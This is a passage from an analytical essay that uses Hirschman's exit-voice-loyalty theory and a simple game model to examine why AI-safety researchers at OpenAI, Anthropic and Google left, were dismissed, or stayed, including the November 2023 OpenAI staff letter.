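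Miles Brundage had better access to OpenAI's leaders than almost anyone else in the table. As senior adviser for AGI readiness, his job was to tell executives and the board how well prepared the company was. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he wrote that he had already told them "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this.

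Brundage said he left OpenAI to publish more freely, to work on problems that affect the whole industry, and to be independent of a company whose policies he was judging. He did not give being ignored as a reason. He called recent additions to the board "steps in the right direction" and told most people who were considering a job at OpenAI to take it. According to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*, he also urged his colleagues to raise concerns inside the company, which he would be unlikely to do if he had found it useless. An adviser who hopes to keep influencing a company has reasons to be polite about it. Still, his explanation is mostly about a better alternative (a higher A in the rule for choosing between exit and voice) and only partly about a lower chance of being heard (a lower p).

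Brundage's complaint about publishing concerns voice, because research papers are one of the few ways an employee can address the public without resigning. He had helped write OpenAI's rules on publication and considered some limits reasonable, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". Others at OpenAI had run into similar trouble. Fortune (2024) recalled that Altman had once rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company. When a company restricts what employees can say in public, leaving becomes more attractive to those who want to speak out.

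Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 with a similar grievance. In a farewell message, he told colleagues that the economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". That account comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources who had spoken to WIRED. The sources said at least one other team member had also left.

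Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring a chief economist. Kwon's reply is compatible with Cunningham's complaint, since a company that feels responsible for the effects of its research has a motive to hold some of it back. There is no report that Cunningham objected before he decided to leave. He now works at METR, which studies the capabilities of AI systems.

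### Resignations with no reported internal objection

Some employees, like Jacob Coxon, objected to things that their employer could not have fixed alone. Steven Adler led safety work on product launches at OpenAI and left in late 2024 after four years. He announced his departure the following January in a post calling the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He argued that even a company that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would have to speed up, because others could cut corners to catch up. Nolan reported no attempt by Adler to raise this inside OpenAI and no reply from the company. But Adler also asked AI companies to be candid about the regulation they need, which OpenAI could have done by itself.

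Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 letter to colleagues at Anthropic is the hardest of these statements to interpret. Sharma wrote that he had seen how difficult it is to let values govern actions in his own life, in society at large and at Anthropic, where he said staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no decision that he disagreed with, and his list of the world's crises went well beyond AI. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* noted that he was also proud of helping to put defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism into use, so Anthropic had acted on at least some of his work.

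Anthropic thanked Sharma and said he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards, according to CNN. This clarified his rank but did not address what he had said about pressure. Neither side mentioned a particular dispute, so his departure is weak evidence either way about internal voice at Anthropic.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay that DT Next republished. She accepted advertising as a source of revenue and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, which require that ads be clearly labeled and not influence answers. She worried that later ads might not, because the advertising business would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. Her suggestions included a surcharge on business customers to subsidize free access, an independent board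 with binding authority over the use of conversations in advertising, and a trust to control users' data.

Hirschman valued voice because it gives management this kind of detail, but Hitzig was writing for newspaper readers. She had spent two years helping shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. She presumably had chances to make such proposals there, but she did not say in the essay whether she had made any.

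Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 after the company agreed to make its systems available on the Defense Department's secure computers. She wrote that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (NPR, via Michigan Public, 2026) also quotes her "deep respect for Sam and the team". OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it would keep discussing such issues with employees and others. Kalinowski objected that the company had decided too fast. If she was right, staff may have had little chance to object before the announcement, and a resignation without an earlier protest could still reflect a failure of internal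 voice.

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which Brundage had led. In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it had become more focused on products and less on research, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less experience with safety than their predecessors. At the end of 2024 OpenAI told her that it was dissolving the team. Members could look for other positions at the company, but she saw none in which she could do the work she wanted.

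Campbell gave this account in court and under cross-examination, although Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. The verdict therefore does not settle whether she was right about the company.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after helping to write safety rules that he found inadequate. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, criticizing "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety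 Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he argued grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, so that an occasional human error would not lead to disaster.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Xinhua summarized the essay at some length and reported no earlier objection to managers. But OpenAI openly defends its strategy of iterative deployment, and its leaders would already have known that some people think it reckless. Robinson may have concluded that they knew the argument and did not accept it.

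Robinson's and Adler's jobs consisted largely of telling the company what could go wrong with a launch. People in such jobs use internal voice every week and may not think to mention it in a statement about why they left. For them in particular, not reporting an objection is poor evidence that they never made one.

### Dismissals after a dispute

Hirschman listed expulsion as one way an organization's leaders can restrict voice. Expulsion removes a critic and warns the colleagues who remain. But a company may also have a good reason to dismiss someone who happens to be a critic. To tell the difference, an outsider would have to know whether the company would have dismissed an equally troublesome employee who had raised no objection.

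The dispute between Timnit Gebru and Google began with a research paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system that now underlies ChatGPT. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote it with several colleagues. She and Google both say the company asked her to withdraw the paper from a conference (Fortune, 2020). They disagree about most of what happened before and after.

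Gebru said in an internal email, printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months, she said, the staff sent her only requests for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the following week. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she could not learn who had written them. She sent a detailed response and got another order to retract.

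Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. The reviewers then found that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Both accounts of the timing may be accurate, since telling the policy staff about a planned paper is different from submitting it for review.

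Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone Dean had consulted. Dean wrote that she had promised to leave and "work on an end date" if Google refused, and that the company accepted her resignation. Gebru wrote "I hadn't resigned" in a post quoted by Information Age, and said she had planned to respond after her vacation. Her manager, Samy Bengio, didn't know of any resignation, according to Vice.

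Google also told her that her email to an internal list for women and their allies was "inconsistent with the duties of a manager". In it she had advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because they made no difference, and to think about pressure from outside the company. She had given up on internal voice and was recommending public voice instead.

Even by Dean's account, Gebru had offered to agree on a leaving date, and Google chose the date for her after reading an email that criticized the company. That is closer to a dismissal than a resignation. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologized a few days later and said Google could have "led a more respectful process", but still called the departure a resignation, according to Misbar's *Google’s Prominent AI Researcher Resigned* (2020).

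OpenAI dismissed two of its safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. Zvi thought the breach looked technical and harmless, but conceded that outsiders could not see what the two had shared and that the company might have had no choice. That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to stop foreign actors from stealing its secrets, and had sent it to board members after a security incident. He said OpenAI formally warned him for this. The alleged leak, by his account, was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

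OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since Aschenbrenner admits to sharing a document but disputes whether it deserved such a severe penalty. A company can use a real but minor offense to get rid of a critic and still truthfully name the rule the critic broke.

Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive who lost her job at OpenAI after opposing its erotica feature, had also raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI accused her of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". CNN reported that OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to "any issue she raised while working at the company", a statement that does not deny she raised issues.

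Later in 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three more safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny, which cited The Wall Street Journal. Outsiders cannot judge whether these departures restricted voice without knowing what the three had said inside the company.

The risk of expulsion can be added to the rule for choosing between exit and voice. Suppose that speaking up has a 20 percent chance of repairing the company and a 25 percent chance of costing the employee the job, and otherwise changes nothing. As in the earlier example, the employee values a repaired company at 100 points and a declining one at 60, and the effort of speaking up costs 5. If the best alternative job is also worth 60, speaking up is worth

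0.20·100 + 0.25·60 + 0.55·60 − 5 = 63

which is better than silence at 60. If the best alternative is worth only 30, speaking up is worth 55.5, and the employee does better to keep quiet. The threat of dismissal thus works best on people with nowhere else to go, and a strong labor market weakens it. The stated reason for a dismissal can take some of that protection away, because other employers may hesitate to hire someone whom a company has accused of leaking or discrimination.

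### How far to believe the accounts

People who resign have an interest in describing their decision as principled, but some observers think the resignation itself is enough to prove their sincerity. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argued that the departures of 2024 should alarm the public whatever the departing employees said about them. Salib reasoned that researchers who believed AI could be catastrophic would leave perhaps the best place in the world to work on the problem only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety.

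Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable, at OpenAI or elsewhere, which is a good reason to think that Leike meant what he said. It also counts against a possibility Salib considered, that OpenAI no longer needed the Superalignment team and its leaders were struggling to stay relevant.

The argument is weaker as evidence about the company, because people who care about safety also leave for other reasons. Brundage thought he could do more from outside, and he recommended OpenAI to others when he left. Sutskever said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally and that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Salib also counted Cullen O'Keefe among the alarming departures, but according to Zvi, O'Keefe had left to become director of research at LawAI. All three had attractive alternatives, as the labor-market explanation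 would predict.

Salib allowed that OpenAI's staff might reasonably disagree about the danger, but argued that it was still irresponsible to disband the team within a year of creating it. That may be so, but a company can make a reckless decision after listening carefully to the people who opposed it, so this criticism of the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI listened.

Confidentiality probably distorts the record more than dishonesty does. Kahn's sources would not give their names because they feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred departing staff from criticizing the company or even mentioning the ban, so the people with the most to complain about had good reason to say nothing. William Saunders, another member of the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. In June he signed the *Right to Warn*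 letter, which called for an end to such agreements. Anyone listing the departures that spring would have recorded that he left without objection.

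## Reasons to stay

Many people who think their employer is building something dangerous stay. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning, is one of them. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes a post in which Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. An employee with this view might stay for the money or out of habit, but Hirschman thought staying could also be a reasoned choice.

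### Loyalty as a calculation

According to Hirschman, members who are free to leave will speak up instead on two conditions. They must be willing to give up the certain benefits of leaving for an uncertain chance of improvement, and they must believe they have some influence over the organization. Loyalty can lead members to seek influence, and it can also result from influence, because members grow attached to an organization in which they have power.

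Hirschman's example of extreme loyalty was the saying "our country, right or wrong". He pointed out that it would make no sense to someone who expected the country to do wrong forever. Loyal members expect that somebody will eventually correct the mistake, even if they can't do it themselves. This expectation makes loyalty different from blind faith, but it can also lead members to stay without speaking up.

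Hirschman also argued that loyalty is most useful where organizations are close substitutes, although it looks least rational there because the organization is so easy to replace. Suppose members value an organization at 100 points and its nearest rival at 60. The organization's quality can fall a long way before anyone has reason to leave, so members have plenty of time to complain. If the rival is worth 98, a drop of 3 points is enough to make everyone switch, perhaps before the leaders have noticed a problem. An attachment worth 10 points would keep members until the organization fell below 88.

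OpenAI and Anthropic are close substitutes for many safety researchers. Both offer high pay and access to powerful unreleased models, and Coxon moved from one to the other. Without some loyalty, a small lapse at either company could drive away the employees most likely to object to the next one. Loyalty delays their departure, but that does little good if they keep quiet. A researcher who switches companies to get away from the AI race will also find that the new employer is part of it.

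### When leaving brings no escape

Someone who stops buying a bad brand of toothpaste no longer has to put up with it, but some organizations affect people who have left them. Economists call a benefit that everyone in a community shares, such as clean air, a public good. Hirschman called a shared harm a public evil. His main example was a family thinking of moving a child from a declining public school to a private one, and his argument can be put in four steps:

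1. The parents who care most about education are the likeliest to leave, and they are also the ones who would press hardest for improvement.
2. When they leave, the public school gets worse.
3. The family still lives among people who attended that school, so its decline affects them too.
4. The parents should therefore count the further decline as a cost of leaving. If that cost is large enough, they do better to stay and complain, even for selfish reasons.

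The argument also applies to an official who thinks her government's nuclear weapons program will lead to war. She can resign, but the war would still endanger her. A person who believes advanced AI endangers everyone is in the same position. Coxon gave up a job and equity at Anthropic but is no safer from the systems the company builds.

The rule for choosing between exit and voice needs another term to cover this. Let H be the harm the employee will suffer, inside the company or outside it, if nobody corrects the problem. Let p be the chance that the company corrects it if she stays and speaks up, and q the chance that it does so if she leaves. She should stay if

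p·R + (1 − p)·D − c + (p − q)·H > A

She faces the harm whether she stays or leaves, so it matters to her choice only if staying changes its probability. In the earlier example, the employee gave voice a 50 percent chance of working. She left because staying was worth 75 points and the other job 80. Suppose that the unrepaired company would also do her 60 points of harm wherever she worked, and that the chance of it correcting itself without her, q, is 40 percent. Staying then gains 6 points, which brings it to 81, so she stays. But she might think that her research mainly helps the company go faster, or that she could put more pressure on it from outside. If either belief raises her estimate of q to 55 percent, staying falls to 72 points and she has more reason to leave than in the original example.

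If the harm is human extinction, H far outweighs the other terms in the rule. If H is 10,000 points, staying gains 10 points if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and loses 10 if it raises the chance by the same amount. Two researchers who are equally afraid of AI, equally well paid and equally fond of their colleagues can therefore reach opposite decisions because they differ slightly in how they judge their own influence.

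Hirschman noticed that people who stay in an organization to prevent a disaster have more reason to stay as the organization gets worse and the disaster looks closer. He thought people mostly used this argument to excuse their opportunism. But he conceded that when a state can cause enormous destruction, it helps if some sensible officials have held back their objections long enough to be involved in decisions during a crisis, provided they speak up then.

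### The officials who stayed through the Vietnam War

In chapter 8 of his book, Hirschman discussed the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign in protest. He drew on James C. Thomson's insider account, *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and then on the National Security Council staff before moving to Harvard in 1966, according to the Overseas Press Club, which gave the article an award.

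Thomson wrote that the administration neutralized its doubters by making them feel at home, which he called the "domestication of dissenters". This suited both the doubters, who wanted to remain part of the group, and their colleagues, who wanted a clear conscience. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts, the others encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make the case against escalation. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues felt that they had heard the other side, but the escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed it when his superior called him a "favorite dove".

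Hirschman added that a dissenter with an official role becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount his objections before he raises them.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap". An official's most valuable asset was a reputation for being effective, which he could lose by objecting too often. He therefore gave way on the current issue to keep his influence for a later one, and could do so indefinitely. Even famous men whose careers were secure kept silent to avoid losing their connection with power. By resigning, they would have given up whatever small chance they had of preventing something bad.

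The administration also found the doubters useful for public relations, because they were good at calming critics who shared their doubts. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time on this, including meetings with delegations of angry clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to add a question mark to the title and lost. An AI company can benefit similarly from employing people known to worry about AI, because outsiders may take their presence as a sign that the company has the danger under control.

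Hirschman thought that believing in their own influence was especially likely to keep people too long in a very powerful organization. The American government could do so much good or harm that even a slight influence over it seemed worth almost any compromise. In the rule, a tiny (p − q) is multiplied by an enormous H. An official can only guess at (p − q), and much of his evidence comes from the people he is trying to influence. An invitation to speak at a meeting raises his estimate even if nobody there intends to change course. Hirschman concluded that the government was more likely to suffer from officials who stayed too long than from those who left too soon.

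Thomson was describing one administration he had served in, and he conceded that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had kept quiet. His account shows how leaders can absorb dissent, but it can't show that resignations would have ended the war sooner. He also thought American officials were reluctant to resign because, unlike British ministers, they had no seat in a legislature to return to. AI researchers have better places to go, including rival companies, universities and nonprofits, so the effectiveness trap should affect them less. But few of those places can offer the same access to unreleased models or to the people who make decisions about those models.

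### The dispute over working at AI developers

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make current AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio (2026) conceded that there were "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He rejected the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it must get there first because only it would behave morally. He thought no country or company was prepared to build such systems safely.

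Bengio also had somewhere for these researchers to go, because he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. This gives him an interest in recruiting them, but it also strengthens his argument. A researcher who can do useful safety work elsewhere gives up less by leaving, and q is higher if that work succeeds.

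Joe Benton had made a similar choice a few weeks earlier, leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued, much as Adler had, that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. If he is right, pressure on the whole industry is more likely to work than persuading one company's managers.

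In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to join Anthropic and help design the character of its Claude models. He did so even though he considered himself substantially more worried than most people there about AI escaping human control. The job has a clear appeal for someone with that worry, because a person who helps decide how a widely used model should behave can affect it directly, while an outside critic has to persuade someone else to change it.

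Some defenders of working at AI companies also defend jobs that make models more capable. They argue that someone else would do the work about as well while caring less about safety, and that a company will take the danger more seriously if its own staff keep arguing that it should. The replacement argument is weakest for the most talented researchers, who are hard to replace. They probably have more influence over the company than most employees for that reason, but they also do more to speed up its progress.

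Another argument for staying is that the public needs people inside AI companies who can warn it at a critical moment, much as Hirschman hoped officials would in a crisis. There are good reasons to doubt this would work. Companies worried about leaks will probably limit their most important information to a few senior people, and restrict it further as the stakes rise. An employee may also get only one chance to warn the public, and would have to recognize the moment and have evidence clear enough to convince outsiders.

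There is better evidence that people who stay can influence a company's politics. OpenAI's Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticized it, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped change the company's direction. OpenAI attributed the change more to what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies said that executives were also adapting to a political backlash against AI. It is therefore unclear how much the employees influenced OpenAI's support for the bills. The bills also concern regulation, whereas Bengio's complaint is about how fast the companies build.

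Employees were also raising that subject internally by November 2026. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. It found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models, and that the internal debate extended to whether to train new ones at all. So some people who stay do speak up, but such a debate can go on for a long time without changing a company's plans, as it did among Ball's colleagues.

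Raymond Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argued that people concerned about AI safety put too much effort into working with AI companies and too little into holding them to account. Douglas would prefer a mixture of the two but thinks that money and status pull people toward the companies. According to Douglas, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made one of its largest grants to obtain a seat on OpenAI's board and has never directly funded campaigns for a pause in AI development. Its chief executive has since joined Anthropic. Douglas had also heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly as a quick route to a job at a frontier company, and thought that junior researchers were too cautious about criticizing these companies. This pull toward the companies resembles the effectiveness trap, except that it can affect people who do not work at them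 yet. Because of it, the number of thoughtful people who choose to work at AI companies is poor evidence that doing so is effective.

The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours took a position between these views in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* Drawing on surveys of people it considered experts, it concluded that such a job could be the best option for some readers but that some roles could be extremely harmful. It advised readers to choose carefully and be willing to leave if they came to think the work was harmful. This advice is sensible but hard to follow because, as 80,000 Hours also warned, social incentives at a company can make it harder to think objectively about the risks. Employees could protect themselves to some extent by writing down, before they start, what would make them leave.

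### Costly entry and costly exit

People may also stay because of what they went through to join. In 1959 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some college women read embarrassing material aloud before they could join a discussion group, which turned out to be very dull. These women rated the discussion more highly than women who had an easy initiation or none. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People dislike thinking they suffered for something worthless, so they persuade themselves that it was worthwhile.

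Hirschman inferred that members who had given up a lot to join an organization would be slow to notice its decline and to complain. He also predicted that once they could no longer deny the decline, they would complain more vigorously than others, because only fixing the organization could then justify what they had given up. An appendix to the book contains a design for an experiment to test this.

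Bengio's account of his own career fits the prediction well, although it concerns a field of research rather than an organization. He wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the work he loved. After ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much", and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks. Employees who chose a company for its reputation could go through something similar, because they have a motive to explain away evidence against that reputation. Coxon, according to Antonin, joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. If Hirschman was right, outsiders may learn little from a quiet period at such a company about how its staff will react to the next serious incident.

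High barriers to leaving have mixed effects on voice. They make complaints less powerful, because managers need not fear that a critic they ignore will leave. But they can also encourage people to complain, as Hirschman thought they had in Columbus. He observed that members often speak up in families and nations, which most people are born into and find very hard to leave. Criminal gangs and totalitarian parties are hard to join and punish people for leaving. Their members notice problems late, and by then have no safe way to object or leave. AI developers are also selective about whom they admit, but their penalties for leaving are far milder, mainly the loss of shares and access.

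### Telling loyalty from silence and neglect

In a passage that Bengio quoted from *Time*, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted that the race would continue. They tried to do their own work as safely as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance that the whole thing would spiral out of control. Their careful work distinguishes them from people who have lapsed into neglect. But they have little hope that things will improve, so "fatalism" describes them better than silent loyalty does. Thomson's domesticated dissenters do object, but in a way that their colleagues have learned to ignore.

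| Reason an employee is still there | Raises objections | Works carefully on safety | Expects improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty with voice | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly through her own efforts |
| Domesticated dissent | Yes, when invited | Yes | Often, with little evidence |
| Silent loyalty | No | Yes | Yes, through other people |
| Fatalism | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Neglect | No | No | No |

Managers can see most of the objections and some of the work. Outsiders see only public objections and can't see what employees expect, so they can't tell silent loyalty from fatalism. Anonymous staff surveys could help distinguish the two by asking whether employees expect the company to correct its mistakes, whether they raised a serious concern in the past year, and whether that concern changed a decision. The last question would also help identify domesticated dissent, in which many employees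 would report that managers had listened but few could name anything that had changed.

The timing of departures can also help distinguish loyalty from neglect. An employee who has stopped trying and is only waiting for her shares will probably leave soon after she receives them, while a loyal colleague will not. An unusual number of resignations just after a large block of shares vests would suggest that some employees who had seemed loyal had stopped trying. This evidence would be weaker if competitors had timed their job offers to the same date.

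## The threat to leave as bargaining power

An employee can tell her managers that she will leave unless something changes. A good alternative job makes this threat more powerful, but it also gives her a reason to leave without arguing for the change. A later, game-theoretic version of Hirschman's theory shows when each effect is stronger.

### The exit-voice game

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, described a contest between a government and a citizen. The same game can describe a company's leaders and a team of employees. Before it begins, the leaders take away something that the team values. The players then move in this order:

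1. The team leaves, stays silent or objects.
2. If the team objects, the leaders either give back what they took or ignore the objection.
3. If the leaders ignore it, the team either leaves or stays.

What the leaders took is worth 1 to whichever side has it. Staying silent is worth 0 to the team, leaving is worth E, and objecting lowers the team's payoff by c. The leaders gain L from keeping the team.

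| Outcome | Team's payoff | Leaders' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The team leaves without objecting | E | 1 |
| The team stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| The team objects and the leaders give way | 1 − c | L |
| The team objects, the leaders ignore it and the team leaves | E − c | 1 |
| The team objects, the leaders ignore it and the team stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving the game starts with the last move. A team whose objection has failed will leave only if E is greater than 0, in which case Clark and colleagues call its exit threat credible. If the team would stay anyway, the leaders have no reason to give way. If it would leave, the leaders give way only if L is greater than 1, in which case Clark and colleagues call them dependent. So voice works only when the threat to leave is credible and the leaders depend on the team. Even then, the team will not object if E is greater than 1 − c, because leaving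 is worth more to it than objecting and winning.

In an invented example, a company's leaders cancel a round of safety tests to launch a model sooner. The tests are worth 10 points to the team, and the earlier launch is worth 10 to the leaders. The team loses 2 points by objecting and gains 4 by leaving, and keeping the team is worth 15 to the leaders. If the leaders ignored an objection, the team would get 2 points by leaving and −2 by staying, so it would leave. The leaders would then get 10 points, but they would get 15 by restoring the tests, so they restore them. The team therefore gets 8 points by objecting, twice what it would get by leaving at once.

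Now suppose that the leaders could replace the team more easily, so that keeping it is worth only 6 points to them, less than the early launch. The team knows this and leaves without objecting, because it would lose 2 points by making a futile objection. Its opinions and job offers are the same as before, but the outcome is the opposite. The table adds two cases in which the value of leaving changes instead.

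| Value of leaving to the team | Value of the team to the leaders | Leaders' response if the team objected | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | Restore the tests | Objects and stays |
| 4 | 6 | Ignore the objection | Leaves without objecting |
| 9 | 15 | Restore the tests | Leaves without objecting |
| −1 | 15 | Ignore the objection | Stays silent |

Two of these teams leave without objecting first, and an outsider could not tell them apart. The team that is easy to replace leaves because voice is hopeless, as in the failed-voice explanation. The team with a 9-point alternative would have won the argument but preferred the alternative, as in the labor-market explanation.

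In this version of the game, the team knows how much the leaders need it, so it never objects in vain. Real employees have to guess. When Clark and colleagues added this uncertainty to their model, some citizens objected, discovered that the government did not need them, and left. Jan Leike's long dispute with OpenAI over computing power could be such a case. In the example, if leaving is worth 4 points, the team should object when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the leaders depend on it. If leaving is worth 7, the chance has to be more than two in three. A better job offer therefore makes people more likely to leave without objecting, even when objecting might have worked.

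Leaders who foresee a credible threat to quit may never provoke it. They would leave the tests alone, so nobody would hear an objection. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a family that reportedly controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". By the same logic, the employees with the most influence at an AI developer may rarely need to complain.

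Clark and colleagues assume that the leaders caused the harm deliberately, so their game leaves out the information that voice gives managers. An engineer who finds a bug in a safety test does not need a rival job offer to get it fixed, because her managers want the test to work too. The conclusion that voice is powerless without exit is plausible only when the interests of employees and managers conflict, as they may over whether to delay a profitable launch.

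### OpenAI's staff and the board in November 2023

The clearest use of an exit threat at an AI developer came after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to OODA Loop. Greg Brockman quit in protest. Over the weekend the board seemed open to taking Altman back, but on Sunday night it told staff he would not return. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

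On Monday the employees wrote in a letter to the board that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. About 500 people had signed at first, and more than 700 had by that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* put the number at 737 of 770 employees, or 96 percent. By the end of the day 747 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

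Altman returned five days after his dismissal. People with backgrounds in technology and business replaced most of the directors who had removed him (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). Brockman returned as president, and Ilya Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

The threat was credible mainly because Microsoft had made leaving easy; the employees wrote that it had assured them there were jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Someone who resigns alone gives up colleagues and a shared project, but these employees expected to take both with them, so the offer became more attractive as more people signed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that the company had prepared plans to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Other companies were also recruiting. Jones (2023), in *Sharks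 are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, named Marc Benioff of Salesforce as one of the most eager.

The number of signatures also mattered. A lone employee who threatens to quit invites retaliation, but a board cannot dismiss 96 percent of a company for disloyalty. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, wrote publicly that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", as did several colleagues. Some signers may have had no intention of moving to Microsoft, and the words "may choose to resign" did not commit them to leaving, but the directors couldn't tell who was bluffing. Clark and colleagues found that such uncertainty helps people with weak alternatives, because leaders may give way to everyone rather than risk losing those who really would leave.

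The directors' dependence on the staff is harder to judge. The employees accused them of telling OpenAI's executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". If the directors meant this, L was close to zero for them and they should have ignored the letter. Three of them did hold out through Monday. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, changed sides and signed the letter. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that year that he had done so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

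The others may have come to care about the company's survival too, but they may also have given way because destroying the company would have done very little for safety. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research, and OpenAI's directors would have had no authority over it.

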